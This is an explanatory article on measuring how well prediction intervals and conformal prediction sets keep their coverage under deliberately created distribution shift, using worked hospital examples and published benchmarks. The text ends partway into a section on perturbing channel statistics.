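# Testing uncertainty estimates and coverage with synthetic distribution shift

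## What the test asks of a model

Many machine learning models express the uncertainty in each prediction as a range of values, or a short list of labels, that should contain the right answer at a stated rate, usually 90% or 95%. Developers check that rate on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Testing with synthetic distribution shift measures how often the ranges or lists still contain the right answer on data that someone has deliberately changed by a known amount.

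Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days each new patient will stay, with an interval of plus or minus three days around each prediction. On a test set of past patients, the interval contains the true length of stay 90% of the time, as the developers intended. Four in five of those patients were under 65. Their stays are fairly easy to predict, so the interval covers 95% of them, but it covers only 70% of stays among patients 65 and over (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90). Then a nearby clinic closes, and older patients soon make up half of all admissions. The model hasn't changed, and patients of a given age and condition stay as long as before, but the interval now covers only 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5% of stays. A ward manager who plans beds around a 90% interval will see stays fall outside it 17.5% of the time instead of 10%.

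An interval's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the true answer. The stated 90% is the nominal coverage, written 1 − α, so α = 0.1 here. The 7.5-point shortfall is the coverage gap.

### Kinds of shift

A model takes an input x and predicts an answer y. For the hospital, x is what the staff know about a patient on arrival and y is the length of stay. The data used to build the model follow a joint distribution p(x, y), the data it meets in use follow q(x, y), and a distribution shift is any difference between the two. Michel (2021) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, that this definition rules out very little. For example, swapping the two labels of a yes/no task, so that q(y | x) = 1 − p(y | x), counts as a distribution shift even though the new task contradicts the old one.

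So researchers usually split the joint distribution into two factors and let one of them change:

- Covariate shift: p(x) p(y | x) becomes q(x) p(y | x). The inputs change ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input) and the relation between input and answer does not. The hospital with more older patients is an example.
- Label shift: p(y) p(x | y) becomes q(y) p(x | y). In a flu epidemic many more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as ever.
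- Concept shift: p(x) p(y | x) becomes p(x) q(y | x). The same patients arrive, but the hospital has a new discharge policy and sends them home a day earlier.

Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the difference as subtle. Suppose 10% of patients have flu, and fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it. Then half of the patients with a fever have flu. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 50% while the fever rates in both groups stay the same, 90% of the patients with a fever have flu, so p(y | x) has changed substantially. Copying extra flu cases into a test set also creates a label shift, and there is no particular reason to expect a method designed for covariate shift to handle it.

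Concept shift is hard to measure when the new inputs never occurred among the old ones, because detecting a change in the relation requires comparing p(y | x) with q(y | x) at the same x. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the existing definitions fail in this case. It instead pairs old inputs with new ones by optimal transport (roughly, moving one distribution onto the other with the least total movement) and compares the answers within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also builds on this approach. The same problem can arise in synthetic tests. A set of heavily blurred photographs may have no images in common with the sharp originals, in which case calling the blur a pure covariate shift depends on the tester's decision that a blurred dog still counts as a dog.

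### Why make a shift on purpose

A natural shift comes from the data's origin, such as another hospital, another country or a later year. A tester creates a synthetic shift by altering, reweighting or generating data. The tester can also leave the data unchanged and alter a representation, the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer, then run the rest of the network on the altered vector.

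The main advantage of synthetic shift is that the test data needs no new labels. Measuring coverage requires the true answer for every test case. Somebody has to collect those answers for data from a new hospital, but a photograph darkened by a script keeps its original label. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) rely on this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, where they corrupt test images and score the predictions against the original labels. They also test their models on images from a completely different dataset, none of which belong to a class the models were trained on. Coverage is not useful there because no set of the models' labels could contain the true answer, so they use measures that need only the predictions.

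The tester can also set the severity of the shift. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020) uses handwritten digits rotated by 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and photographs with 16 types of corruption at five levels each. This gives a curve of coverage against severity, whereas a single new hospital would give one point. The tester also knows what caused a drop in coverage. A real second hospital differs from the first in its patients, equipment and record-keeping all at once, and any of these could cause the drop.

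The original label stays correct only if the alteration leaves the true answer unchanged, and somebody has to check that it does. For example, a 6 rotated 180 degrees looks like a 9, but the script still labels it a 6.

### Coverage, width and what they leave out

A method that maps an input x to a prediction set C(x) has coverage at level 1 − α if P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. Coverage on a test set is the fraction of examples for which y is in C(x). This fraction has sampling error, so a result of 89% on a small test set does not prove that the method misses a 90% target.

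High coverage alone is of little use. As an extreme case, the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a method that ignores the data and returns every possible answer with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. This method has 90% coverage under any shift, but it is useless. Tests therefore also measure width, which is the length of an interval or the number of labels in a set. When two methods have the same coverage, the one with the smaller width is better. Under shift, Kompa and colleagues want coverage to stay high while width grows, because users can at least see from a wider interval that the data are unfamiliar to the model.

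The definition above also averages over all inputs, so statisticians call it marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stronger and requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for each x. The hospital's intervals had 90% marginal coverage but not 90% conditional coverage, because coverage was 95% for one group and 70% for the other.

Under covariate shift, p(y | x) stays the same, so the coverage c(x) at each input x does too. Coverage on the new data is the average of c(x) over q(x). If c(x) were 90% everywhere, no covariate shift could lower coverage. A covariate shift lowers coverage exactly when it moves weight towards inputs where coverage was already poor, so such a test can be seen as a search for inputs with poor coverage that don't show up in the average. A covariate shift can also raise coverage. For example, a hospital with only younger patients would get 95%. Concept shift, by contrast,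 changes c(x) itself.

With a small number of groups, one can require conditional coverage by setting a separate interval width for each. For continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must return an interval of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α, which makes it no better than the useless method above.

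Coverage is one of several things people mean by good uncertainty estimates. Another is probability calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers. For example, it should rain on about 20% of the days when a model gives a 20% chance of rain. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each. For classifiers, ECE normally concerns only the top label, as Kompa and colleagues note, whereas coverage depends on all the labels in the prediction set. A forecaster with no skill can still have a good ECE, because giving the long-run frequency of rain every day results in perfect probability calibration.

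A third property is ranking, meaning that the cases with high uncertainty are the ones where the model is wrong. Ovadia and colleagues test this by discarding every prediction below a confidence threshold, computing accuracy on the rest, and repeating with higher thresholds. A model can have either ranking or coverage without the other. Cutting every interval of a good model to a third of its length keeps the order from most to least certain, but coverage collapses. The hospital's intervals are all six days long, so they cannot rank cases, even on the day when their coverage is exactly 90%.

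### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction methods turn the output of any model into sets or intervals with guaranteed coverage. They are the natural subject for these tests because the guarantee is a theorem, so one can see which assumption a shift violates. The common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as follows.

1. Split the labelled data in two. Train the model f on one part and keep the other, of n cases, as the calibration set.
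2. Give each calibration case a score that measures how badly the true answer fits the prediction. For a numerical answer the usual choice is the absolute error, sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every answer whose score is at most q̂. With the absolute error this is the interval from f(x) − q̂ to f(x) + q̂.

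The hospital's three days could be such a threshold. For a classifier, the score of a label can be minus the probability the model gives it, and the set then contains all labels above a certain probability.

The proof needs the n + 1 in step 3. Suppose n = 100 and α = 0.1, so that k = 91, and no scores are tied. The new case is covered if its score, computed with its true answer, is among the 91 smallest when pooled with the 100 calibration scores. The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as it does for independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks, so coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest calibration score would give 90/101, just short of 90%. With fewer than nine calibration cases at this α, k is larger than n and the method has to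 return an infinite interval.

The rest of the argument is counting and requires no assumption about the quality of the model. A bad model gets wide intervals. The training data don't have to resemble the other data, since the ranks involve only the calibration cases and the new one. A model trained in one country and calibrated in another keeps its guarantee in the second, probably with wider intervals. The guarantee breaks when later cases differ from the calibration set. If older patients with large errors become more common, the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. It lands near the top too often, and the threshold is too low for it because it was set largely by younger patients' scores.

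### Other sources of intervals

Most of the other methods in these tests come from deep learning. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement is the measure of uncertainty. For regression, Kompa and colleagues train 40 networks and use the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the networks' predictions as the ends of a 95% interval.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by randomly switching off some of its units on each pass. Kompa and colleagues make 200 passes per input and again trim 2.5% from each end.

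Variational inference replaces a network's fixed weights with probability distributions that approximate the Bayesian posterior given the data. Each prediction then has a variance, which gives an interval.

Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's raw outputs by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, before they are converted to probabilities. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the order of the labels.

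Quantile regression trains a model to predict, say, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the answer for each input, which form a 90% interval. A conformal version then moves both ends outwards or inwards by a threshold computed from the calibration set to get the conformal guarantee.

Kompa and colleagues form a prediction set from a classifier's probabilities by taking the smallest group of labels whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − α. If the probabilities are wrong, so is the coverage. None of the non-conformal methods guarantees its coverage for an arbitrary model and distribution, even without distribution shift. For example, forty networks may all predict that a patient will stay about six days, while actual stays may vary widely around six.

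### The order of work

A test needs a baseline measurement on unshifted data, or an existing fault will be mistaken for an effect of the shift. The tester then creates the shift, at several severities if possible, and runs the method with the same threshold, temperature and weights that were set on the original data. Recalibrating on the shifted data would make the calibration and test cases exchangeable again, which would remove the mismatch being tested.

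The tester next measures coverage and width at each severity and compares them with the values expected from theory. In the hospital example, expected coverage is 82.5% when half the patients are over 65. If measured coverage were 70%, something besides the age mix must have changed. In other cases the benchmark is an oracle, a procedure given the true shift, which the tester knows from having created it. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) compares such an oracle with methods that must estimate the label shift, using controlled shifts of three regression datasets and synthetic data. Plugging in an estimated shift gives close to oracle coverage when the data identify the shift well, but is fragile when they don't.

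The last step is to check against real data, which for the hospital means admission records from after the clinic closed. The extra older patients in the synthetic version came from the hospital's own files. If the clinic's former patients are sicker than those patients, or stay longer because they live alone, then 82.5% was too optimistic.

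## Building a shifted test set from the data

A tester can shift data before they reach the model by reselecting cases or by altering them. Drawing extra older patients from a hospital's files is reselection, because it changes the mix of patients but leaves each record as it was. Adding errors to the recorded ages is alteration.

Reselection suits a change in the mix of cases, as long as the test set already has enough of those that will become common. It can't produce a patient older than anyone in the data. Alteration suits a change in how inputs reach the model, such as a cheaper camera or a badly adjusted blood-test machine, and it works even when nobody has an example of the change yet. But the tester has to justify keeping the original labels for the altered inputs.

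### Changing the mix of groups

Suppose a model's prediction sets cover 95% of cases in an easy group and 75% in a hard one. If the test set mixes easy and hard cases 75:25, coverage is 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 75 = 90%. If the tester reverses the mix to 25:75, coverage falls to 0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 75 = 80%, though no prediction has changed. If h is the fraction of hard cases, coverage is (95 − 20h)%, so no mix of these two groups can lower it below 75%.

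The number of hard cases limits the size and precision of the shifted test. If 250 of 1,000 test cases are hard, a shifted set of 25% easy and 75% hard cases can contain at most 333 cases, unless the tester draws some more than once. With only 20 hard cases, the standard error of the hard group's coverage would be about 10 percentage points, and repeating cases would not reduce it.

*Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests coverage at a nominal 90% by remixing source groups. Each dataset is divided into three groups, such as the phases of a pandemic, and each of ten trials uses 100 random mixtures of them as test sets. Random mixing mostly produces moderate shifts. If all mixtures of three groups are equally likely, the group with the worst coverage makes up more than 90% of the mixture in only one draw out of 100 on average.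 Testing each group alone finds the worst case directly.

The groups can also be the classes themselves. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, resample Amazon product reviews to study quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is in a batch of unlabelled data. They draw test samples of 500 reviews in which the share of positive reviews runs from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Because they pick reviews at random within each class, p(x | y) stays the same and the result is a label shift. For problems with more than two classes, they describe three schemes that Lipton and colleagues proposed:

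- Knock-out shift removes part of one class.
- Tweak-one shift sets the share of one class and divides the remainder evenly among the others.
- Dirichlet shift draws all the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions.

Critics of such sampling say that many of the resulting proportions are implausible, since hardly any shop will see its reviews go from 2% positive to 98%. Splitting a large dataset by date instead preserves the real changes in proportions, but González and colleagues note that suitable datasets are rare, often yield too few samples and sometimes contain little shift.

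Picking images at random within a class can also misrepresent a real shift. Plankton researchers often group many species into a few broad classes, and when a class becomes more common, it is frequently because a single species in it has multiplied. Random resampling would instead increase all the species in proportion, so the class shares would be right but the mix of images within the class would not match a real bloom.

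### Exponential tilting

Where there are no natural groups, a tester can give every case its own probability of selection. Exponential tilting does this with a number gᵢ that says how strongly to favour case i and a strength τ ≥ 0:

wᵢ = exp(τgᵢ) / Σₖ exp(τgₖ)

The tester then draws cases with replacement according to these weights. At τ = 0 all weights are equal, so there is no shift. In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use tilting to build practice tasks for a model that makes predictions from tables. Their choices of gᵢ work just as well for testing coverage, though they didn't use them for that.

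| Shift | Choice of gᵢ | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A random value for each label | Inputs within each label | Label shares, and so the labels expected at a given input |
| Covariate | Minus the distance from xᵢ to a random centre | Labels expected at a given input | Inputs |
| Conditional | Minus the distance from xᵢ to a random centre chosen for its label | Label shares | Inputs within each label, and so the labels expected at a given input |

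For conditional shift, the tester has to normalise the weights separately within each label, because normalising them over all cases together would usually change the label shares too. When the answers are numbers, Li and colleagues sort them into ten bins and treat each bin as a label.

A tester can create conditional shift, a change in the relation between input and answer, by reselecting records without altering any of them. In the hospital data, the tester could favour young patients among the long stays and old patients among the short ones. Age would then no longer predict length of stay as it did before.

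Li and colleagues make the three shifts comparable by giving each the same Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the old, which is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. On a pool of n cases, it is Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ). Its derivative with respect to τ is τ times the variance of gᵢ under the weights, so it never falls as τ grows, and a search by repeated halving can find the τ that gives a chosen value. They choose 0.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which moves a 50/50 split of two labels to about 72/28. If one case in a pool of 1,000 has the highest gᵢ, the largest possible divergence is log 1000, or 6.9 nats, where the test set is that case copied 1,000 times.

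Shifts with the same divergence can lower or raise coverage. In the example with groups covered at 95% and 75%, a shift of 0.1 nats from the 75:25 mix can raise the hard group's share to about 46%, which lowers coverage to 85.9%, or cut that share to about 8%, which raises coverage to 93.4%.

Reselecting cases leaves each label unchanged, but the resulting shift may not be of the kind claimed. A covariate shift requires the selection to depend only on the model's inputs. Suppose that patients who live alone stay longer, and that the hospital model's inputs don't include whether a patient lives alone. Selecting more of these patients would raise the average stay among patients with identical inputs, so p(y | x) would change. The reviews have a similar problem. González and colleagues make a covariate shift by varying the share of book reviews against electronics reviews, which works only if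 the same words express the same opinion in both. "Light" is praise for a laptop but perhaps not for a history book.

### Cutting out a range of answers

A tester can also shift the training data and leave the test data unchanged. For the hospital, the tester could train and calibrate only on stays of up to ten days, then test on stays of every length. Gustafsson and colleagues use this kind of shift in a regression benchmark.

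The cut selects on the label, length of stay, so it creates a label shift. The shift is extreme because the training set has no stays above ten days. A model trained on it will probably predict little above ten, so intervals of plus or minus three days would miss nearly every stay longer than 13 days. Reweighting the calibration set can't fix this, because that set has no stays above ten days either.

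The test labels all stay correct. But the method requires retraining, so it tests the procedure that produced the model, not the model already in use on the ward.

### Corrupting and moving images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard collection of altered photographs, ImageNet-C. They started with the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 corruptions from four families:

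- Noise: Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light, shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which can come from bit errors.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions. Where possible, the corruption also varies randomly within a severity, so that each photograph has different fog, for example. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. A careful tester would therefore compress the clean baseline images in the same way.

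Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions because they want to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen. The same reasoning rules out calibrating on them in a coverage test. They also distinguish their measure, an average over common corruptions, from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change an attacker could design against a particular model. Prediction sets that keep 90% coverage on foggy images may still fall below 90% under an adversarial attack.

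*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the collection contains no occlusions, translations or rotations, so a tester has to add these separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich include translation and rotation in a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, where a photograph might slide sideways one pixel per frame. They count how often the predicted class changes between frames. This needs no labels, but it measures only stability, so a model that predicts the same wrong class in every frame still scores well.

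On small images of handwritten digits, testers often rotate the digit or apply a rolling translation, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. With both methods, a larger setting does not always produce a stronger shift. If the image is 28 pixels wide, rolling it by 14 pixels cuts a centred digit in half, but rolling it by 28 restores the original. Similarly, a 0 rotated by 180 degrees still looks much like an upright 0.

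An altered image can keep its original label only if its true class stays the same. Rotating digits by 180 degrees breaks this condition because 6s become 9s and 9s become 6s. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of all ten digits, and a model returns one label per image, always the digit a person would read. After the rotation, its measured coverage would be 80% even though it made no mistakes, because the 6s and 9s, a fifth of the images, now have the wrong labels. Leaving out those two digits or keeping rotations well short of 180 degrees avoids the problem.

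If heavy fog completely hides a dog, the label "dog" is still correct because the dog is in the scene. No model could identify it from the image, but a method can still keep its coverage by returning a large set of labels. A drop in coverage here is therefore a failure to express uncertainty, unlike a drop on the rotated 6s, which is an error in the test. Having a few people label a sample at the highest severity helps tell the two cases apart. If they confidently choose a different class, the original labels are wrong. If they can't tell, the labels may still be correct, and the tester should look at the size of the label sets as well as coverage.

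Altering text, for example by rewording a prompt to a language model, also works only if the correct answer stays the same, and rewording may change it.

### Corrupting tables

van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, use five ways of damaging a table of numbers, each with a severity s between 0 and 1:

- Gaussian noise adds a random amount with standard deviation σs to each value.
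- Masking replaces each value with zero with probability s. They standardise the features beforehand, so zero is the average value.
- Scaling multiplies everything by 1 + s, as a wrongly calibrated sensor might.
- Permutation replaces each value, with probability s, by one from another row of the same column.
- Outlier injection moves a fraction s of the values up or down by three standard deviations of their column.

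Permutation destroys the relations between columns but leaves the range and frequency of values in each column unchanged, so checking one column at a time would reveal nothing wrong. At s = 0.8, an average of about seven features in a row of nine come from other rows.

They compare deep Gaussian processes and deep sigma point processes with a baseline, deep ensembles of neural networks. A Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution for each answer, usually with more spread far from the training data, and a deep Gaussian process stacks several layers of these. A deep sigma point process is a variant that passes a few learned points through the layers instead of random samples. The regression task is to predict a quantity between 0 and 21 angstroms for 45,730 candidate protein structures, and the classification task is to recognise epileptic seizures in 11,500 one-second recordings of brain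 activity. They train each model five times and test it at severities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 without retraining.

For regression, their calibration error is the average absolute difference between nominal and measured coverage over a range of nominal levels, so it measures coverage error. On the clean protein data, it was 2.6 percentage points for the sigma point process, 11.2 for the ensemble and 13.2 for the deep Gaussian process.

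As severity rose, the ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11, a poor level, while the errors of both other models grew. The abstract therefore describes the ensemble's calibration as more robust. But the sigma point process still had the lowest calibration error at most severities because it started so much lower. The ensemble also had the least accurate predictions on the clean protein data, with a mean absolute error of 5.5 angstroms compared with 3.4 for the deep Gaussian process. Its intervals were too wide at the middle and high confidence levels, which may have left room for extra errors before coverage fell short.

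On the seizure data, all three models kept a low calibration error. The sigma point process had the lowest median at most severities, but its results varied more under strong shift and its accuracy fell faster than the ensemble's. van der Lende and colleagues pool all five kinds of damage in their plots, so readers can't tell whether a single kind, such as permutation, caused most of the degradation.

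Whether the old answers remain valid depends on what the altered numbers represent. Suppose a tester changes a patient's age from 45 to 80. If the 80 represents a typing error, the patient is still 45 and the old length of stay is right. If it represents a patient who is 80, the old length of stay no longer applies, and nobody knows the right one. Likewise, a permuted row in the protein data makes sense as a faulty record of a real protein, but it does not describe any protein that exists.

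So to keep the old labels, the tester must treat the damage as an error in the record. After enough typing errors, some of the patients recorded as 45 are really 80, and patients recorded as 45 stay longer on average than before. The relation between the recorded input and the answer has changed, even though the patients have not. Tabular noise is therefore not a pure covariate shift, although researchers often call it one. González and colleagues, for instance, give a partly damaged sensor as an example of covariate shift.

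Some tests avoid the problem by not using the labels. In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) move every feature about four standard deviations from its usual value, so far that the original labels would be meaningless under almost any interpretation. ("Coverage" in their title refers to how often a network's units have been in a given state.) They score only whether uncertainty is higher on the altered rows. Their method did best on this test in six of ten datasets, but on unaltered data its uncertainty had the weakest correlation with the size of the model's errors in seven of ten. A method's uncertainty can evidently rise on unusual inputs without tracking the model's errors, so a good result on this kind of test is not evidence of good coverage.

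### Generating new cases

Changing age alone produces odd patients, such as 80-year-olds with the blood pressure and medical history of people half their age. Selecting real 80-year-olds from the data avoids this, but the data may contain very few of them. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes generating the missing cases with a method called 3S.

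1. Train a generative model on the real test set, so that it can fill in the remaining columns of a row when given some of them.
2. Choose a new distribution for one or more columns, for example by raising the average age by ten years.
3. Draw values from that distribution and let the generator fill in the rest of each row, including the answer.
4. Run the model under test on the generated rows, then repeat with other sizes of shift.

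3S was evaluated by how closely it estimated a model's accuracy on a large set of real data with the same shift. On the Adult census dataset, its estimates were off by 2.6 percentage points on average. Shifting the feature in the real rows gave an error of 5.9 points, and rejection sampling, which reselects real rows to match the new distribution, gave 15.9. Rejection sampling did so poorly because it depends heavily on a few rows in the sparse regions.

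In a harder test with a natural shift, van Breugel and colleagues trained models on American cancer records and estimated their accuracy on British ones, given only the British distributions of some of the features. The average error was 2.3 points for 3S, 18 for rejection sampling and 25.8 when accuracy on the American test set was used as the estimate. Three established methods that were given all the British inputs, but not the outcomes, had errors between 20 and 25 points.

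A generated case gets its label from the generator rather than from an existing case, so the generator's p(y | x) must be correct and remain correct in the new population. If British patients with the same records have different outcomes, the method cannot detect this, and van Breugel and colleagues exclude such changes from its scope. They also warn that the method may fail when there are only a few real cases.

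Their results concern accuracy, and a generator has to meet a stricter standard to be useful for testing coverage. Coverage depends on how widely the answers scatter, including the rare extreme ones. A generator that gets the average stay right for each type of patient but makes the stays too similar would estimate average length well but greatly overestimate coverage. Before using generated data for a coverage test, the tester should generate an unshifted set and check that coverage on it matches coverage on the real data.

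### Changing the answers

A tester can create a concept shift by keeping the inputs and changing the labels. Xu and colleagues replace each numerical answer Y with a number drawn uniformly between Y and 1.5Y, and measure coverage on 100 randomly shifted versions of the data.

In the hospital example, a four-day stay would become anything from four to six days, and a 20-day stay anything from 20 to 30. Suppose the model predicted both original stays exactly, with intervals of plus or minus three days. The interval for the short stay would always contain the new value. The interval for the long stay would end at 23 days, so it would contain the new value only 30% of the time. Scaling the answers therefore affects cases with large answers most. The effect also depends on where zero is on the scale, so scaling temperatures would give a different shift in Celsius than in Fahrenheit, and a temperature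 of zero would not change at all.

In a classification task, the tester can move the boundary between classes. González and colleagues label reviews as positive or negative by choosing a cutoff on a five-star scale. Raising the cutoff from 2.5 to 3.5 stars makes every three-star review negative, which relabels 9.4% of their book reviews without changing the text.

After such a change, the new labels replace the old ones and are correct by definition. The rule that produced them still needs justification, because no check against the inputs can show it to be wrong. A stricter rating policy could plausibly move a cut point. It is harder to imagine a process that lengthens every hospital stay by a random amount of up to half its length, and a result under that rule is weak evidence about what would happen under, for example, a new discharge policy that sends everyone home a day early.

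### Why the cause of the errors matters

Two shifts can both make a model worse and still affect its intervals differently. Suppose the errors of a regression model follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An interval of ±1.645σ around the prediction then has 90% coverage. If a shift moves the average error to bσ and multiplies the spread by k, coverage becomes

Φ((1.645 − b)/k) − Φ((−1.645 − b)/k),

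where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

With a bias of one standard deviation (b = 1, k = 1), coverage is Φ(0.645) − Φ(−2.645), or 73.6%. With doubled noise and no bias (b = 0, k = 2), it is Φ(0.8225) − Φ(−0.8225), or 58.9%.

The bias and the doubled noise also need different corrections. Under the bias, about 26% of the answers lie beyond one end of the interval and 0.4% beyond the other, and moving the interval by one standard deviation restores 90% coverage without widening it. Under doubled noise, the misses divide equally between the two ends, and restoring 90% coverage requires doubling the width. A tester can distinguish the two cases by recording which side of the interval each miss falls on, but not from coverage alone.

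A synthetic shift should produce the kind of error the tester is worried about. A machine that reads too high on every sample tends to cause bias, so adding random noise to its readings would imitate the problem poorly. Scaling the answers at random, as Xu and colleagues do, causes both bias and extra spread.

### Setting the severity

The raw setting of a shift is a bad measure of its severity. Masking and scaling need not be equally severe at the same setting, such as s = 0.4. The same noise also has different effects on different models. If a model's prediction changes by β for each unit of an input, noise with standard deviation t in that input adds an error with standard deviation |β|t to the prediction. If the model ignores the input, β = 0 and the noise has no effect.

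Lost accuracy is a better scale for the severity of a shift. The tester measures accuracy on clean data, adjusts each shift until accuracy has fallen by chosen amounts, such as 5, 10 and 20 percentage points, and compares coverage at those points. For regression, the tester uses the rise in average error instead. By this standard, the doubled noise above was more severe than the bias, because it raises the root-mean-square error by 100% while the bias raises it by 41%. Noise that raises the error by only 41% leaves coverage at 75.5%, close to the 73.6% under bias, so most of the apparent difference in coverage came from comparing shifts of unequal severity.

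When testing several models, the tester should set the levels with one reference model. Otherwise a robust model would receive stronger shifts than a fragile one, because it takes a stronger shift to reduce its accuracy by the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a reference model in a similar way to score classifiers. Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so they add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities of each corruption and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption.

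False labels also reduce accuracy, so the tester has to check the labels first. Otherwise the tester would record the upside-down 6s and 9s as a severe shift.

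## Simulating shift inside the model

A tester can also create a shift by altering a representation partway through a neural network. For a network g(h(x)), where h(x) is the representation of the input x and the head g is the rest of the network, the tester picks a vector δ and computes g(h(x) + δ). The input and its label stay the same.

Shifting the representations directly helps when nobody knows how to imitate a change in the inputs. If the hospital orders a new kind of blood-test machine, the staff may not know how its readings will differ, so they can't write a script that alters the old ones. They can still measure how far their patients' representations would have to move before the intervals fail. The test also takes little compute, since the tester calculates h(x) once per case and reruns only the head for each new δ.

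Suppose the last step of the hospital's network is a weighted sum, so the predicted stay is w · h(x) + b. Adding δ to h(x) changes the prediction by w · δ days. The interval still extends three days on either side of the prediction, because its width comes from unperturbed calibration cases. If w · δ = 2, the interval runs from one day below the original prediction to five days above it. A patient who stays two days less than the original prediction now falls outside the interval, and one who stays four days more falls inside.

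### Why direction matters more than length

For example, a classifier might choose between two labels by the sign of a single logit (the raw output before conversion to a probability). The logit is w · h, where the representation h has 512 coordinates and the weight vector w has length 1. If the tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every coordinate, the noise vector δ has a length of about 0.1 × √512 ≈ 2.3. But the logit changes by w · δ, which has a standard deviation of only 0.1, because almost all of the noise is at right angles to w and doesn't change the logit.

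Suppose the logit is 2 and the chosen label is correct. The noise would have to lower the logit by 20 standard deviations to flip the prediction, which will never happen. If the tester instead puts all the noise along w, a standard deviation of 1 flips Φ(−2) = 2.3% of such predictions, and a standard deviation of 2 flips Φ(−1) = 15.9%. Noise spread evenly over all coordinates would need a length of about 45 to flip 15.9%.

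A prediction can flip without a loss of coverage. Suppose calibration produces a rule that includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. The true label then stays in the set as long as its logit is above −1.39. Under noise of 2 along w, the set loses the true label in 4.5% of cases, far fewer than the 15.9% that flip. The more common harm is a wider set. In another 33% of cases the set contains both labels, whereas without noise it always contained one.

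### Noise at a bottleneck

The simplest choice is δ ~ N(0, σ²I), independent noise with the same variance in every coordinate. *CRISP* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a network that outlines organs and blood vessels in medical scans. An encoder compresses the scan into a small representation, the bottleneck, and a decoder expands this into a probability for every pixel. *CRISP* adds ten random draws of δ, with σ = 0.35, to the bottleneck and decodes each result. Pixels with the top confidence grade in all ten outputs form an inner region, and pixels above the lowest grade in at least one output form an outer region. The network takes both regions as extra inputs, predicts again, and repeats this about three times.

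The method is meant to produce better outlines on unfamiliar scans. In one experiment, the network was trained on lung scans with a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels stand out, and then applied to scans without it. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, rose from 33 to 59 out of 100. So the noise is useful, but this is weak evidence that it resembles a missing contrast agent, because the method also retrains the network several times and the experiment tested no other kind of perturbation. Fang and colleagues say that the noise is not meant to reproduce every real shift.

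The method of Fang and colleagues relies on pixels inside the organ still ranking above those outside it, even if the inside pixels' probabilities fall from, say, 0.9 to 0.4. The April version of their paper called this an empirical law, and the July version calls it a working assumption. Even if the ranking always held, it would not protect coverage, because a rule that includes pixels with a probability above 0.5 would still drop a pixel that fell to 0.4.

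The outer region is fairly close to a prediction set, since Fang and colleagues expect it to contain the whole organ almost surely. They score the final outline but not how often the outer region contains the whole organ. A tester with correct outlines could check this by measuring the share of organ pixels that fall inside the region.

### Channel means and variances

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each layer outputs a stack of maps called channels. Each channel records where one pattern occurs in the image. The mean and standard deviation of each channel carry much of the image's style, such as its colour and contrast. Programs can repaint a photograph in the style of a painting by replacing these two numbers in each channel.

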